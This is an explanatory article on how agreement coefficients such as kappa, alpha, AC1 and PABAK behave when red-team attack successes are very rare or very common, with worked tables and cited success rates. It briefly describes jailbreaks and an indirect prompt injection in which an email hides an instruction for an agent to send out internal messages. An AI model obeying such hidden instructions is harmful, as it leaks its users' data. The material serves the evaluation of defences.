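# Kappa, alpha and their corrections when almost every attack fails or almost every attack succeeds

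## Agreement coefficients and the judging of attacks

An agreement coefficient measures how far two or more raters give the same labels to the same cases, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Psychologists, physicians and content analysts have long used them to check whether their labels are reproducible. The two best known are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

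In red-teaming, researchers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A person or program has to decide whether each attack worked, and researchers often cite a high agreement coefficient as a reason to trust those decisions. But these coefficients are poorly suited to most red-team data, because one outcome vastly outnumbers the other. Two raters can then agree on 95% or more of cases and still get a kappa close to zero.

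### From an attack to a success rate

Most attacks on language models take one of two forms. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt meant to make the model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) will read during a task. In an example from Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a user asks an agent to summarise an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's recent internal messages.

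After the system responds, a person, a program or another language model judges whether the attack succeeded. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, define the judge as a function that takes the model's response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. They leave out the jailbreak prompt because the attacker may have disguised the request too heavily for anyone to match the response against it. Injection tests can sometimes use a more mechanical judge. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program inside the test environment checks whether the injection succeeded.

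The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge labels successful. The prevalence is the share that actually succeed. The two differ whenever the judge makes unequal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

### Why one outcome dominates

The plainest counts come from two large public competitions, in which most attacks failed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition from that year in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and a little over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in 271,588 chats, or 3.2%. The same successes make up 12.8% of that competition's 67,634 submissions, so the success rate is four times as high per submission as per chat.

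Attacks succeed even less often against the best-defended models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark developed from the second competition, using 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time.

When a target is as weak as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, failed attacks are the rare class. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the second competition, has since launched a public tracker of AI risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded against Nemotron 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

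Repeated attempts can also produce a high success rate against a fairly strong target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's rate as 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The reported rates are lower, which suggests that successes cluster, with attacks succeeding quickly in some scenarios and repeatedly failing in others. For Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reported 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model on every target behaviour, so the success rate counted by behaviours was 100%, although only 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

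Anthropic's system card gives both kinds of count side by side. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browser tests. The figures here are for models without extra safeguards.

| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 without thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
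| Computer use, Opus 5 with thinking | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Browser, Opus 5 with thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) |

In the second row, the large majority of attempts are failures, but nearly all scenarios are successes. With Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, so the success class was empty. A judge normally rules on single attempts, so most of the labels that raters compare will be failures unless the target is weak or the researchers selected attacks that worked.

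### The two-by-two table and the correction for chance

The coefficients are easiest to follow on a balanced case. Suppose two raters label the same 100 attacks:

| | Second rater: success | Second rater: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: success** | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| **First rater: failure** | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of cases to which the two raters give the same label, here (40 + 45) / 100 = 0.85. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain why this figure is hard to compare between studies. Two people who label at random agree half the time if there are two categories and a third of the time if there are three. Raters who both use one label most of the time also agree often by chance, which is why kappa falls when nearly every attack fails.

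The usual remedy is to estimate how much agreement chance would produce, the expected agreement, and to put it into a common form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are all ratios of this form. They differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement.

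**Cohen's kappa (1960).** Cohen gave each rater a separate tendency to say "success", estimated from that rater's own totals. If the first rater calls a share *r* of the cases successes and the second a share *c*, then

expected agreement = *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*)

For the table above, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.5008, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5008) / (1 − 0.5008) = 0.70.

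**Scott's pi (1955).** Scott pooled the labels of both raters and used one common tendency, *m* = (*r* + *c*) / 2:

expected agreement = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

Here *m* is 0.475, expected agreement is 0.50125 and pi is 0.699. Pi never exceeds kappa, because its expected agreement is larger by (*r* − *c*)² / 2. Pi and kappa are equal when the two raters use each label at the same rate as each other.

**Fleiss' kappa (1971).** Fleiss extended the pooled approach to any number of raters. Observed agreement becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over cases. If two of three raters call an attack a success and the third calls it a failure, one of the three pairs agrees and the case scores 1/3. Expected agreement is again *m*² + (1 − *m*)², where *m* is now the share of successes among all raters' labels. The name is misleading, as Klein (2018) points out in *Implementing a general framework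 for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*. With two raters the formula reduces to Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, so a paper that reports "kappa" without saying which one may mean Fleiss' or Cohen's.

**Krippendorff's alpha (1970).** Krippendorff worked with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs that differ, 0.15 in the example. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn without replacement from the common pool differ. With 95 successes and 105 failures in the pool, that chance is 2 × 95 × 105 / (200 × 199) = 0.5013, and alpha is 0.701. Alpha can also be calculated with several raters and with missing labels, though a case with only one label is excluded. For ordered or numerical labels, a researcher can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. This option has no use for success-or-failure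 verdicts, where alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample adjustment that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement metrics, mistakenly equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa. The balanced table is too even to show the error, but a more lopsided one in Gwet's chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* does show it. In that table, one rater puts 55 of 100 cases in the first category, the other puts 40 there, and they agree on 75. Kappa is 0.510, pi is 0.499 and alpha is 0.501. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, alpha would fall to 0.499 and kappa would stay the same.

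Such gaps are small when the raters use the labels about equally often. The larger dispute is over the expected agreement, and later coefficients such as AC1 and PABAK keep the common form but replace the expected-agreement term.

### What counts as a good value

Most readers interpret a kappa of 0.70 using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. In Klein's reproduction of the scale, agreement is "poor" below 0, "slight" from 0 to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

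These bands are conventions. The mathematics of kappa gives no reason to put a boundary at 0.60, and other authors have proposed different scales. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted, and computational linguists have often used a single cut-off of 0.67. Artstein and Poesio cite earlier work by Di Eugenio and Glass in which the choice between individual and pooled totals could put a study above or below that cut-off.

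Sampling error is a further difficulty. According to Klein, Gwet objects that researchers look up a coefficient in the scale as if it were exact. Gwet proposes starting from the top band and adding up the probability that the true value lies in each one, until the sum passes 95%. The balanced table's kappa of 0.70 would be "substantial" if looked up directly, but its standard error is roughly 0.07. The top band then has a probability of about 6% and the top two together about 89%, which is below 95%, so under Gwet's method the agreement is only "moderate".

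### Agreement between raters and accuracy of a judge

Papers often use the same coefficient for two different purposes. Kappa and its relatives were built to measure agreement among interchangeable raters. Several people label the same responses, none of them is the authority, and the researcher wants to know whether the instructions are clear enough for another person to reproduce the labels. Artstein and Poesio call this reliability, and they treat it as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two lenient judges that both count a vague, useless answer as a successful jailbreak will agree very well.

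Checking a judge differs from measuring agreement between two raters because the judge is compared with reference labels that the study treats as correct. These are usually human labels, taken after the annotators have settled their differences. The natural measures are sensitivity, the share of true successes that the judge calls successes, and specificity, the share of true failures that it calls failures. If the first rater in the balanced table is the judge and the second is the reference, sensitivity is 40/46, or 0.87, and specificity is 45/54, or 0.83. If the roles are swapped, they become 0.82 and 0.88. Kappa is 0.70 either way because its formula is symmetric in the two raters.

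That symmetry matters for anyone who wants to report an ASR. In the balanced table, the judge's ASR is 49% and the reference gives 46%, a three-point error, because nine false successes and six missed ones nearly cancel. Another judge catches all 40 true successes but also passes 15 of 60 true failures as successes, so it reports an ASR of 55% where the reference gives 40%. Its error is fifteen points, yet observed agreement is again 0.85, and pi and alpha are exactly the same as for the first judge. Kappa is 0.71, very slightly higher than for the first judge, because the gap between the two raters' totals, which is the error in the ASR, lowers expected agreement in Cohen's formula.

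Sensitivity and specificity also describe a judge separately from the attacks it happens to see. An invented judge, called the example judge from here on, has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98. Given 50 true successes and 50 true failures, it would on average correctly label 45 of the successes and mislabel one of the failures as a success. Its observed agreement with the reference labels would be 0.94 and its kappa 0.88, well inside the top band. If true successes become rare while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its kappa falls.

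## How kappa and alpha behave as one class takes over

Statisticians accept the same arithmetic but disagree about whether kappa's fall is a defect, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts. Much of the debate goes back to Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low kappa* (1990), which used small tables to show that kappa can change greatly while observed agreement stays the same. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) reproduces four of these tables, each with 100 cases. The top row here is the balanced table from the previous section.

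| Both raters: success | First rater only | Second rater only | Both raters: failure | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

### The two paradoxes

The raters agree on 85% of cases in both tables, but kappa is 0.70 in the balanced table and 0.32 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided table, one rater labels 90% of cases as successes and the other labels 85%. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). The raters therefore achieved 7 of the 22 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

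The reason is easier to see if kappa is in the same form as alpha:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is 0.15 in both tables, but expected disagreement is 0.50 in the balanced table and 0.22 in the lopsided one. The same 15 disputed cases therefore reduce kappa more than twice as much in the lopsided table. The result would be the same if the raters had agreed on 80 failures and five successes. According to *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020), reviewers who screen papers for a literature survey see the same effect, because their include-or-exclude decisions can also fall mostly on one side.

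The other paradox concerns raters who use the labels at different rates. The two raters call 60 and 70 cases successes in the third row, and 60 and 30 in the fourth. The fourth row looks like a worse match, yet kappa doubles from 0.13 to 0.26. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, works through both tables and finds that Scott's pi also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19. Expected agreement in Cohen's formula drops by 0.08. Half of that drop comes from the wider gap between the raters' totals, which pi ignores, and half from the pooled share of successes, which moves closer to an even split, from 65% to 45%.

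When successes are rare, kappa depends much more on the overall share of positive labels than on the difference between the raters' shares. Gwet held observed agreement at 80% and varied how often each rater used the positive label. When each rater used it half the time, kappa was 0.60. When it made up 10% of both raters' labels combined, kappa was between −0.11 and 0, regardless of how much the two raters' totals differed.

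### Kappa as a function of prevalence

When one rater is a judge and the other is the reference label, the expected shares in the table depend only on the prevalence of true successes (*p*), the judge's sensitivity (*Se*) and its specificity (*Sp*).

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: success** | *p* × *Se* | *p* × (1 − *Se*) | *p* |
| **Reference: failure** | (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) | (1 − *p*) × *Sp* | 1 − *p* |

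The judge calls a share *q* of all cases successes, where

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

In any two-by-two table, observed agreement minus expected agreement equals twice the gap between the share both raters call successes and the share they would both call successes by chance. Here that gap is *p* × *Se* − *p* × *q*, which simplifies to *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J*, with *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1. Expected disagreement is *p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *q*. Dividing one by the other gives

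kappa = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *J* / [*p* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) × *q*]

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, give an equivalent formula in terms of the four cells.

At a prevalence of 50%, kappa equals *J*, so the example judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.98, scored 0.88 on the balanced set. At a prevalence of 1%, *q* is 0.0288, the numerator is 0.0174 and the denominator is 0.0382, so kappa is 0.46. The next table gives the expected results for 10,000 cases at four levels of prevalence.

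| Prevalence | True successes caught | True successes missed | False successes | Observed agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 100 | 94.0% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 180 | 97.2% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 198 | 97.9% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 200 | 98.0% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The judge is the same in every row, and its observed agreement with the reference labels rises as successes become rarer. But its kappa drops from "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale when 10% of attacks succeed to "slight" when 0.1% do. Red-team data can fall anywhere in this range. If the true success rate were 3.4%, as measured in the 2025 agent competition, the example judge's kappa would be about 0.72. If it were 0.2%, as measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 5, kappa would be about 0.15.

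### Why the fall is slow at first and then steep

As the share of attacks that succeed falls from 50% to 10%, expected disagreement falls from 50% of cases to 18.6%. Observed disagreement also falls, from 6% to 2.8%, because most of the judge's errors at 50% were missed successes, and there are now fewer successes to miss. The ratio of observed to expected disagreement changes little, so kappa does too.

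Once prevalence drops below 10%, observed disagreement can fall only slightly further. Nearly every case is now a true failure, and the judge mislabels 2% of those however rare successes become. Expected disagreement keeps falling towards the same 2%, reaching 3.8% at 1% prevalence and 2.2% at 0.1%. The ratio of observed to expected disagreement therefore approaches one, and kappa approaches zero.

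An approximation for low prevalence gives the turning point:

kappa ≈ 2 × *p* × *J* / [*p* × (1 + *Se*) + (1 − *Sp*)]

While the term with *p* dominates the denominator, *p* roughly cancels, so kappa stays flat. Once the false-success rate, 1 − *Sp*, dominates, kappa shrinks in proportion to *p*. For the example judge, the two terms are equal at a prevalence of about 1.05%. As a rule of thumb, a sensitive judge's kappa has lost about half its value by the time the prevalence falls to half the false-success rate.

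Specificity therefore controls where the steep part begins. Raising the example judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 would lift its kappa at 1% prevalence only from 0.46 to 0.49. Cutting its false-success rate from 2% to 0.2% would lift kappa to 0.86. The steep part would then start at a prevalence about ten times lower, and kappa would be 0.46 at 0.1%. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90, kappa would rise slightly as successes became rarer, from 0.90 at 50% prevalence towards 0.95.

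This dependence can reverse the ranking of two judges. Take a stricter judge with sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.998, which misses four in ten successful attacks. On a balanced set its kappa is 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the example judge. At 1% prevalence its kappa is 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the example judge. Tuning a judge's threshold to maximise kappa when successes are rare would therefore favour a judge that misses many of them. Holzmann and Klar prove more generally, for simple statistical models of the two classes, that as the minority class shrinks, the classifier with the best kappa catches a very small share of it. In their simulation with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a relative of kappa with the same weakness, the best-scoring classifier caught 77% of the minority class at a prevalence of 30%, but only 32% at 1%.

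When almost every attack succeeds, observed disagreement depends mainly on the judge's sensitivity instead of its specificity, and it stays close to the rate at which the judge misses successes. The example judge misses 10% of successes but mislabels only 2% of failures, so its kappa falls sooner than it does when almost every attack fails. Its kappa is 0.63 when 90% of attacks succeed and 0.15 when 99% do.

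Two human annotators will usually have a lower kappa with each other than a judge with the same error rates has against perfect reference labels, because both annotators make mistakes. Gwet calculated agreement and kappa for two raters with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 whose errors are independent given the true class. Their observed agreement is 82% at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Two annotators with the example judge's error rates would have a kappa of 0.78 on a balanced set and 0.27 at 1% prevalence. Real annotators often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which would make their agreement and kappa higher than in these calculations.

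### Zero, undefined and negative values

Suppose a faulty program returns "failure" for every attack. If 1% of the reference labels are "success", the program agrees with the reference on 99% of cases, but its kappa is 0. Kappa's numerator is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the two are equal whenever one rater uses only one label.

Careful raters can also produce a kappa of 0. In *ragR*, a paper on software for testing answers generated from retrieved documents, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked two people to check whether the retrieved text supported each of 30 statements. One annotator accepted all 30 and the other accepted 29, so they agreed on 97% of the statements, but kappa was 0.

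If both raters put every case in the same class, expected agreement is 1 and kappa becomes zero divided by zero. Alpha is also undefined, because its expected disagreement is zero. In two of the three experiments in *ragR*, both annotators rated all 30 answers fully relevant, so kappa was undefined despite their perfect agreement. Kappa would also be undefined for two raters who labelled every attack on Anthropic's strongest browser safeguards correctly, because no attack succeeded.

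Kappa is negative when raters give the rare label to the same cases less often than chance predicts. If two raters each mark 5% of cases as successes and never mark the same case, they agree on 90% of cases, but kappa is −0.05. In general, if each rater marks a share *r* with no overlap, kappa is −*r* / (1 − *r*), which is just below zero when *r* is small. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a table of this kind, with all the agreement in one cell and a negative kappa. In one of Rehman and colleagues' comparisons between their language-model judge and the annotators, agreement averaged 93.1% over 175 statements but kappa averaged −0.010, because the judge and the annotators rarely marked the same statements as unsupported.

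### The small-sample term in alpha

Because Krippendorff draws labels without replacement, no label can pair with itself, and expected disagreement is slightly higher than under Scott's pi. With *N* labels in the pool (two per case when there are two raters), the relation is

alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / *N*

With 200 cases and two raters, *N* is 400, and the term adds 0.0025 if pi is zero. With 20 cases it would add 0.025, which is still too small to offset the effect of a rare class. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) simulated 81 combinations of sample size, number of raters, number of categories and strength of agreement. The true values of alpha and Fleiss' kappa differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

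If the whole pool contains a single "success" label, the term makes observed and expected disagreement equal, so alpha is exactly 0 for any number of cases, while pi is slightly negative.

Alpha can still be too low when there are few cases. In simulations with normally distributed scores, Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient*, found a downward bias of up to nearly 10% with 16 cases and four raters, and of about 30% with four cases and 16 raters. With two raters and several hundred cases, this bias matters much less than the number of rare labels.

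### Two successes in 200 cases

So far the calculations have used expected values, as if the sample were very large. A real validation sample may contain only a few cases of the rare class. Suppose two raters label 200 attacks and both mark the same two as successes. Then the second rater changes one of those labels to "failure", and afterwards the first rater changes their label on the other attack to "failure".

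| Labels changed | Both raters: success | One rater only | Both raters: failure | Observed agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 198 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 198 | 99.5% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 198 | 99.0% | −0.005 | −0.0025 |

Changing two labels out of 400 lowers kappa from its maximum to just below 0. If the second rater had changed both labels, kappa would have been 0. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, describes the same mechanism. When one category dominates the ratings, expected agreement is so close to observed agreement that a small change in either causes a large change in kappa.

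A confidence interval should show this fragility, and researchers often compute one with the bootstrap. They draw 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. After thousands of such resamples, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. But the chance that a resample contains neither of the two cases with a "success" label is (198/200)²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Every label in such a resample is "failure", so kappa is undefined.

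Dropping the undefined resamples does not solve the problem. With no labels changed, every remaining resample gives a kappa of exactly 1, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. With one label changed, the interval runs from 0 to 1. About 23% of all resamples contain the disputed case but not the agreed success, which makes kappa 0, and another 23% contain the agreed success but not the disputed case, which makes kappa 1. With both labels changed, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0, which looks very precise for a result that depends on two cases.

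Undefined values quickly become less common as the number of rare cases grows. With five successes among the 200, fewer than 1% of resamples would miss them all. In the other resamples, one or two disputed cases would still change kappa by a large amount.

### Interval methods for kappa and alpha

Confidence intervals for Cohen's kappa often use a large-sample variance formula by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, as in *Assessing method agreement for paired repeated binary measurements administered by multiple raters* (2018). For the table with one label changed, this formula gives a standard error of 0.315. The 95% interval around 0.66 then runs from 0.05 to 1.28, although kappa cannot exceed 1. For the table with no labels changed, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

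For Fleiss' kappa, Zapf and colleagues advise against the formula-based confidence interval altogether. In their simulations, it contained the true value much less often than the intended 95%, even with samples of up to 1,000 cases. They calculated the interval from a standard error that is strictly valid only for testing whether the true coefficient is zero. Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) derives a different variance formula for the pooled coefficient, which does not assume that raters label independently.

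In the same simulations, the ordinary bootstrap had coverage close to 95% at 200 cases for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. Krippendorff's separate bootstrap for alpha did badly. In a check with 100 cases, its nominal 95% interval had a median coverage of about 60%. His procedure redraws the observed disagreement but keeps the expected disagreement fixed. Treating expected disagreement as fixed is an especially poor assumption when one class is rare, because it depends on the same few labels. In the 200-case table, expected disagreement halves between the first and last rows.

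Hughes is less favourable to the bootstrap. Recalculating expected disagreement in every resample improved coverage, but coverage was still too low in simulations with four to 16 cases. Hughes proposes a jackknife instead, which leaves out one case at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. On a dataset of Krippendorff's with 12 cases and four raters, the customary bootstrap gave an alpha of 0.74 with an interval from 0.46 to 1.00. The new method gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.95.

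The two results are compatible because Zapf and colleagues tested samples of 50 or more cases, while Hughes tested 16 or fewer. Neither study covers rare attack successes. Zapf and colleagues simulated only category probabilities of at least 0.1 and three or more raters. Hughes could check coverage only on continuous scores, because alpha for categorical labels has no precisely defined population value. The jackknife would also fail on the 200-case table with one label changed. Leaving out the one disputed case removes all disagreement, and the method then has to divide by zero. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* gives another interval, based on an arcsine transformation, and applies it to the 50 breast cancer biopsies from Zapf and colleagues' case study.

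Sometimes the interval around kappa does show how little information the data contain. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator put four trials in the "community" class, one put none and one put six. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1, kappa's full range.

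Adding cases does not guarantee a narrower interval. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible*, a post that recommends AC1 as an alternative, reports that the largest possible standard error of Fleiss' kappa for two raters never drops below about 0.31, however many cases a study includes. Most studies will do better than this worst case, but the table with one label changed, where the standard error was 0.315, matches it almost exactly. If the researchers added 20,000 attacks that both raters called failures, kappa would still be about 0.67 and its standard error about 0.31.

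## The case for changing the chance correction

Some statisticians conclude from results like these that kappa and alpha estimate chance agreement badly when one class is rare, and they propose other ways to calculate it. Gwet uses an example with 125 cases, in which two raters both gave the common label to 118 and disagreed about the other seven. They agreed on 94.4% of cases, but expected agreement under Scott's pi is 94.6%, so pi is −0.03. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, is 0.94, and PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is 0.89, even though the raters never gave the rare label to the same case.

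### Easy cases and hard cases

The argument for AC1 starts from how people label things. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* cites a 1981 account by Grove and colleagues, in which clinicians diagnose textbook cases with little error and may guess at the others. Judging attacks is probably similar. Raters can easily label a flat refusal as a failed attack and a full set of working instructions as a successful one. They are more likely to guess when the model complies only in part or gives vague instructions.

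Kappa's chance correction treats the two raters' labels as independent on every case, as if neither rater had read it. If both raters call 99% of attacks failures, the agreement expected by chance is about 98%. But if most of the responses are flat refusals, raters who read them will agree because the responses are refusals, and little of that agreement is due to chance. Gwet argues that independence is a reasonable assumption only for the cases on which a rater guesses, and that these are usually a small part of the sample.

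Gwet also argues that kappa doesn't fit Cohen's own description of it as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". Calculating that proportion would require an estimate of how many agreements came from guessing, and kappa's formula contains no such estimate. In *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet extends the criticism to alpha, which has the same kind of chance term. The choice between alpha and AC1 matters little when raters use several categories fairly evenly. For example, when five raters sorted 40 newspaper articles into four categories, alpha was 0.48 and AC1 was 0.51.

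### How Gwet derives AC1

In Gwet's model, each rater guesses on some share of the cases, choosing either label with equal probability, and labels the rest correctly. A chance agreement is any agreement in which at least one rater guessed. The "true" coefficient is the share of cases on which the raters agree after chance agreements are removed from the sample.

Suppose two raters label 1,000 attacks and each guesses on 10% of them, independently of the other.

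- On 810 attacks neither rater guesses, and they agree on all of them.
- On the other 190 at least one rater guesses, and they agree on half, or 95.
- Removing those 95 chance agreements leaves 905 attacks, so the true coefficient is 810 / 905 = 0.895.

The common form gives the same result. Observed agreement is 0.905, expected agreement is 95 / 1,000 = 0.095, and (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.895. Expected agreement is therefore the product of two probabilities:

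expected agreement = P(at least one rater guesses) × P(they agree, given a guess)

The second probability is 1/2, because a fair coin matches the other rater's label half the time, whatever that label is. The first is harder to obtain, since nobody records which labels were guesses. Gwet estimates it from *m*, the pooled share of "success" labels. Coin tosses would produce an even split, so he treats an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. His measure is the variance of a single label, *m* × (1 − *m*), divided by the largest value that variance can take, which is 1/4. This gives 4 × *m* × (1 − *m*), and therefore

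expected agreement for AC1 = 1/2 × 4 × *m* × (1 − *m*) = 2 × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Expected agreement under AC1 reaches its maximum of 0.5 at *m* = 50%, where Scott's pi has the same expected agreement. At *m* = 10% it is 0.18 for AC1 and 0.82 for pi, and at 1% it is 0.02 for AC1 and 0.98 for pi. The two values always add up to 1. As *m* approaches 0 or 100%, expected agreement under AC1 approaches 0, so AC1 approaches the observed agreement.

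Estimating the amount of guessing from the label totals is risky, because an evenly split sample might consist entirely of easy cases. If half of the 1,000 attacks in the example truly succeeded, *m* would be 50% and the formula would imply a guess on every attack, although the raters guessed on only 19% of them. AC1 would be 0.81, the same as kappa and well below the true value of 0.895.

The estimate works much better when successes are rare. If no attack succeeded, every "success" label would come from a guess, *m* would be 5%, and the estimate would be 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 19%, which is exactly right. At a prevalence of 1%, AC1 is 0.893 and kappa is 0.14. If Gwet's model is right, AC1 is most accurate in the samples where kappa is lowest.

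The assumption that an unsure rater guesses as if tossing a fair coin is more doubtful. Grove and colleagues, among others, thought that a rater in doubt would favour the more common category. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet replies that a rater who thinks one category more likely should choose it, and that this choice is no longer random. But a rater who knows that nearly all attacks fail may well call every doubtful case a failure. Two raters who did this would agree on the hard cases without having understood them, and AC1 would treat almost none of that agreement as chance.

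Aickin (1990) had earlier built a coefficient on the same distinction between easy and hard cases. It is also called alpha but is unrelated to Krippendorff's. Aickin divides the agreements reached without guessing by the total number of cases, while Gwet first removes the chance agreements from that total. In the 1,000-attack example, Aickin's definition would give 0.81 instead of 0.895. Gwet compares the coefficients on 100 patients whom two clinicians sorted into three types of back pain. The clinicians agreed on 65 patients, and kappa was 0.32, Aickin's alpha 0.40 and AC1 0.53.

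### PABAK and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient

A simpler remedy is to fix expected agreement in advance. Brennan and Prediger (1981) set it at 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories. With two categories,

coefficient = (observed agreement − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 2 × observed agreement − 1

A fixed level of chance agreement makes sense if raters are free to use each label as often as they like. Their label totals then result from reading the cases, so there is no reason to treat those totals as a description of how the raters would guess. In *Agree or Disagree?*, Xie traces the two-class version of this coefficient to S, a statistic Bennett and colleagues published in 1954, and lists Holley and Guilford's G-index of 1964 among the later equivalents.

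Byrt, Bishop and Carlin reached the same formula in 1993 by asking what pulls kappa away from it. They defined two indices:

prevalence index = (cases both call successes − cases both call failures) / all cases

bias index = (successes for the first rater only − successes for the second only) / all cases

Writing *PI* and *BI* for these, they showed that

kappa = (PABAK − *PI*² + *BI*²) / (1 − *PI*² + *BI*²)

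Kappa equals PABAK when the prevalence and bias indices are both zero, so PABAK is the kappa the raters would have had with the same observed agreement if each had split the cases evenly between the two classes. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's lopsided table, where the raters agreed on 80 successes and five failures, the prevalence index is 0.75, the bias index is 0.05 and PABAK is 0.70. With these values, the formula gives the kappa of 0.32 found earlier.

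Xie rewrites AC1 in the same terms:

AC1 = (PABAK + *PI*²) / (1 + *PI*²)

A lopsided split between the labels lowers kappa but raises AC1, which is 0.81 for the same table. AC1 is never below PABAK, and the two are equal when the pooled labels split evenly. AC1 does not depend on the bias index, so it does not share kappa's odd tendency to rise when two raters use the labels at different rates.

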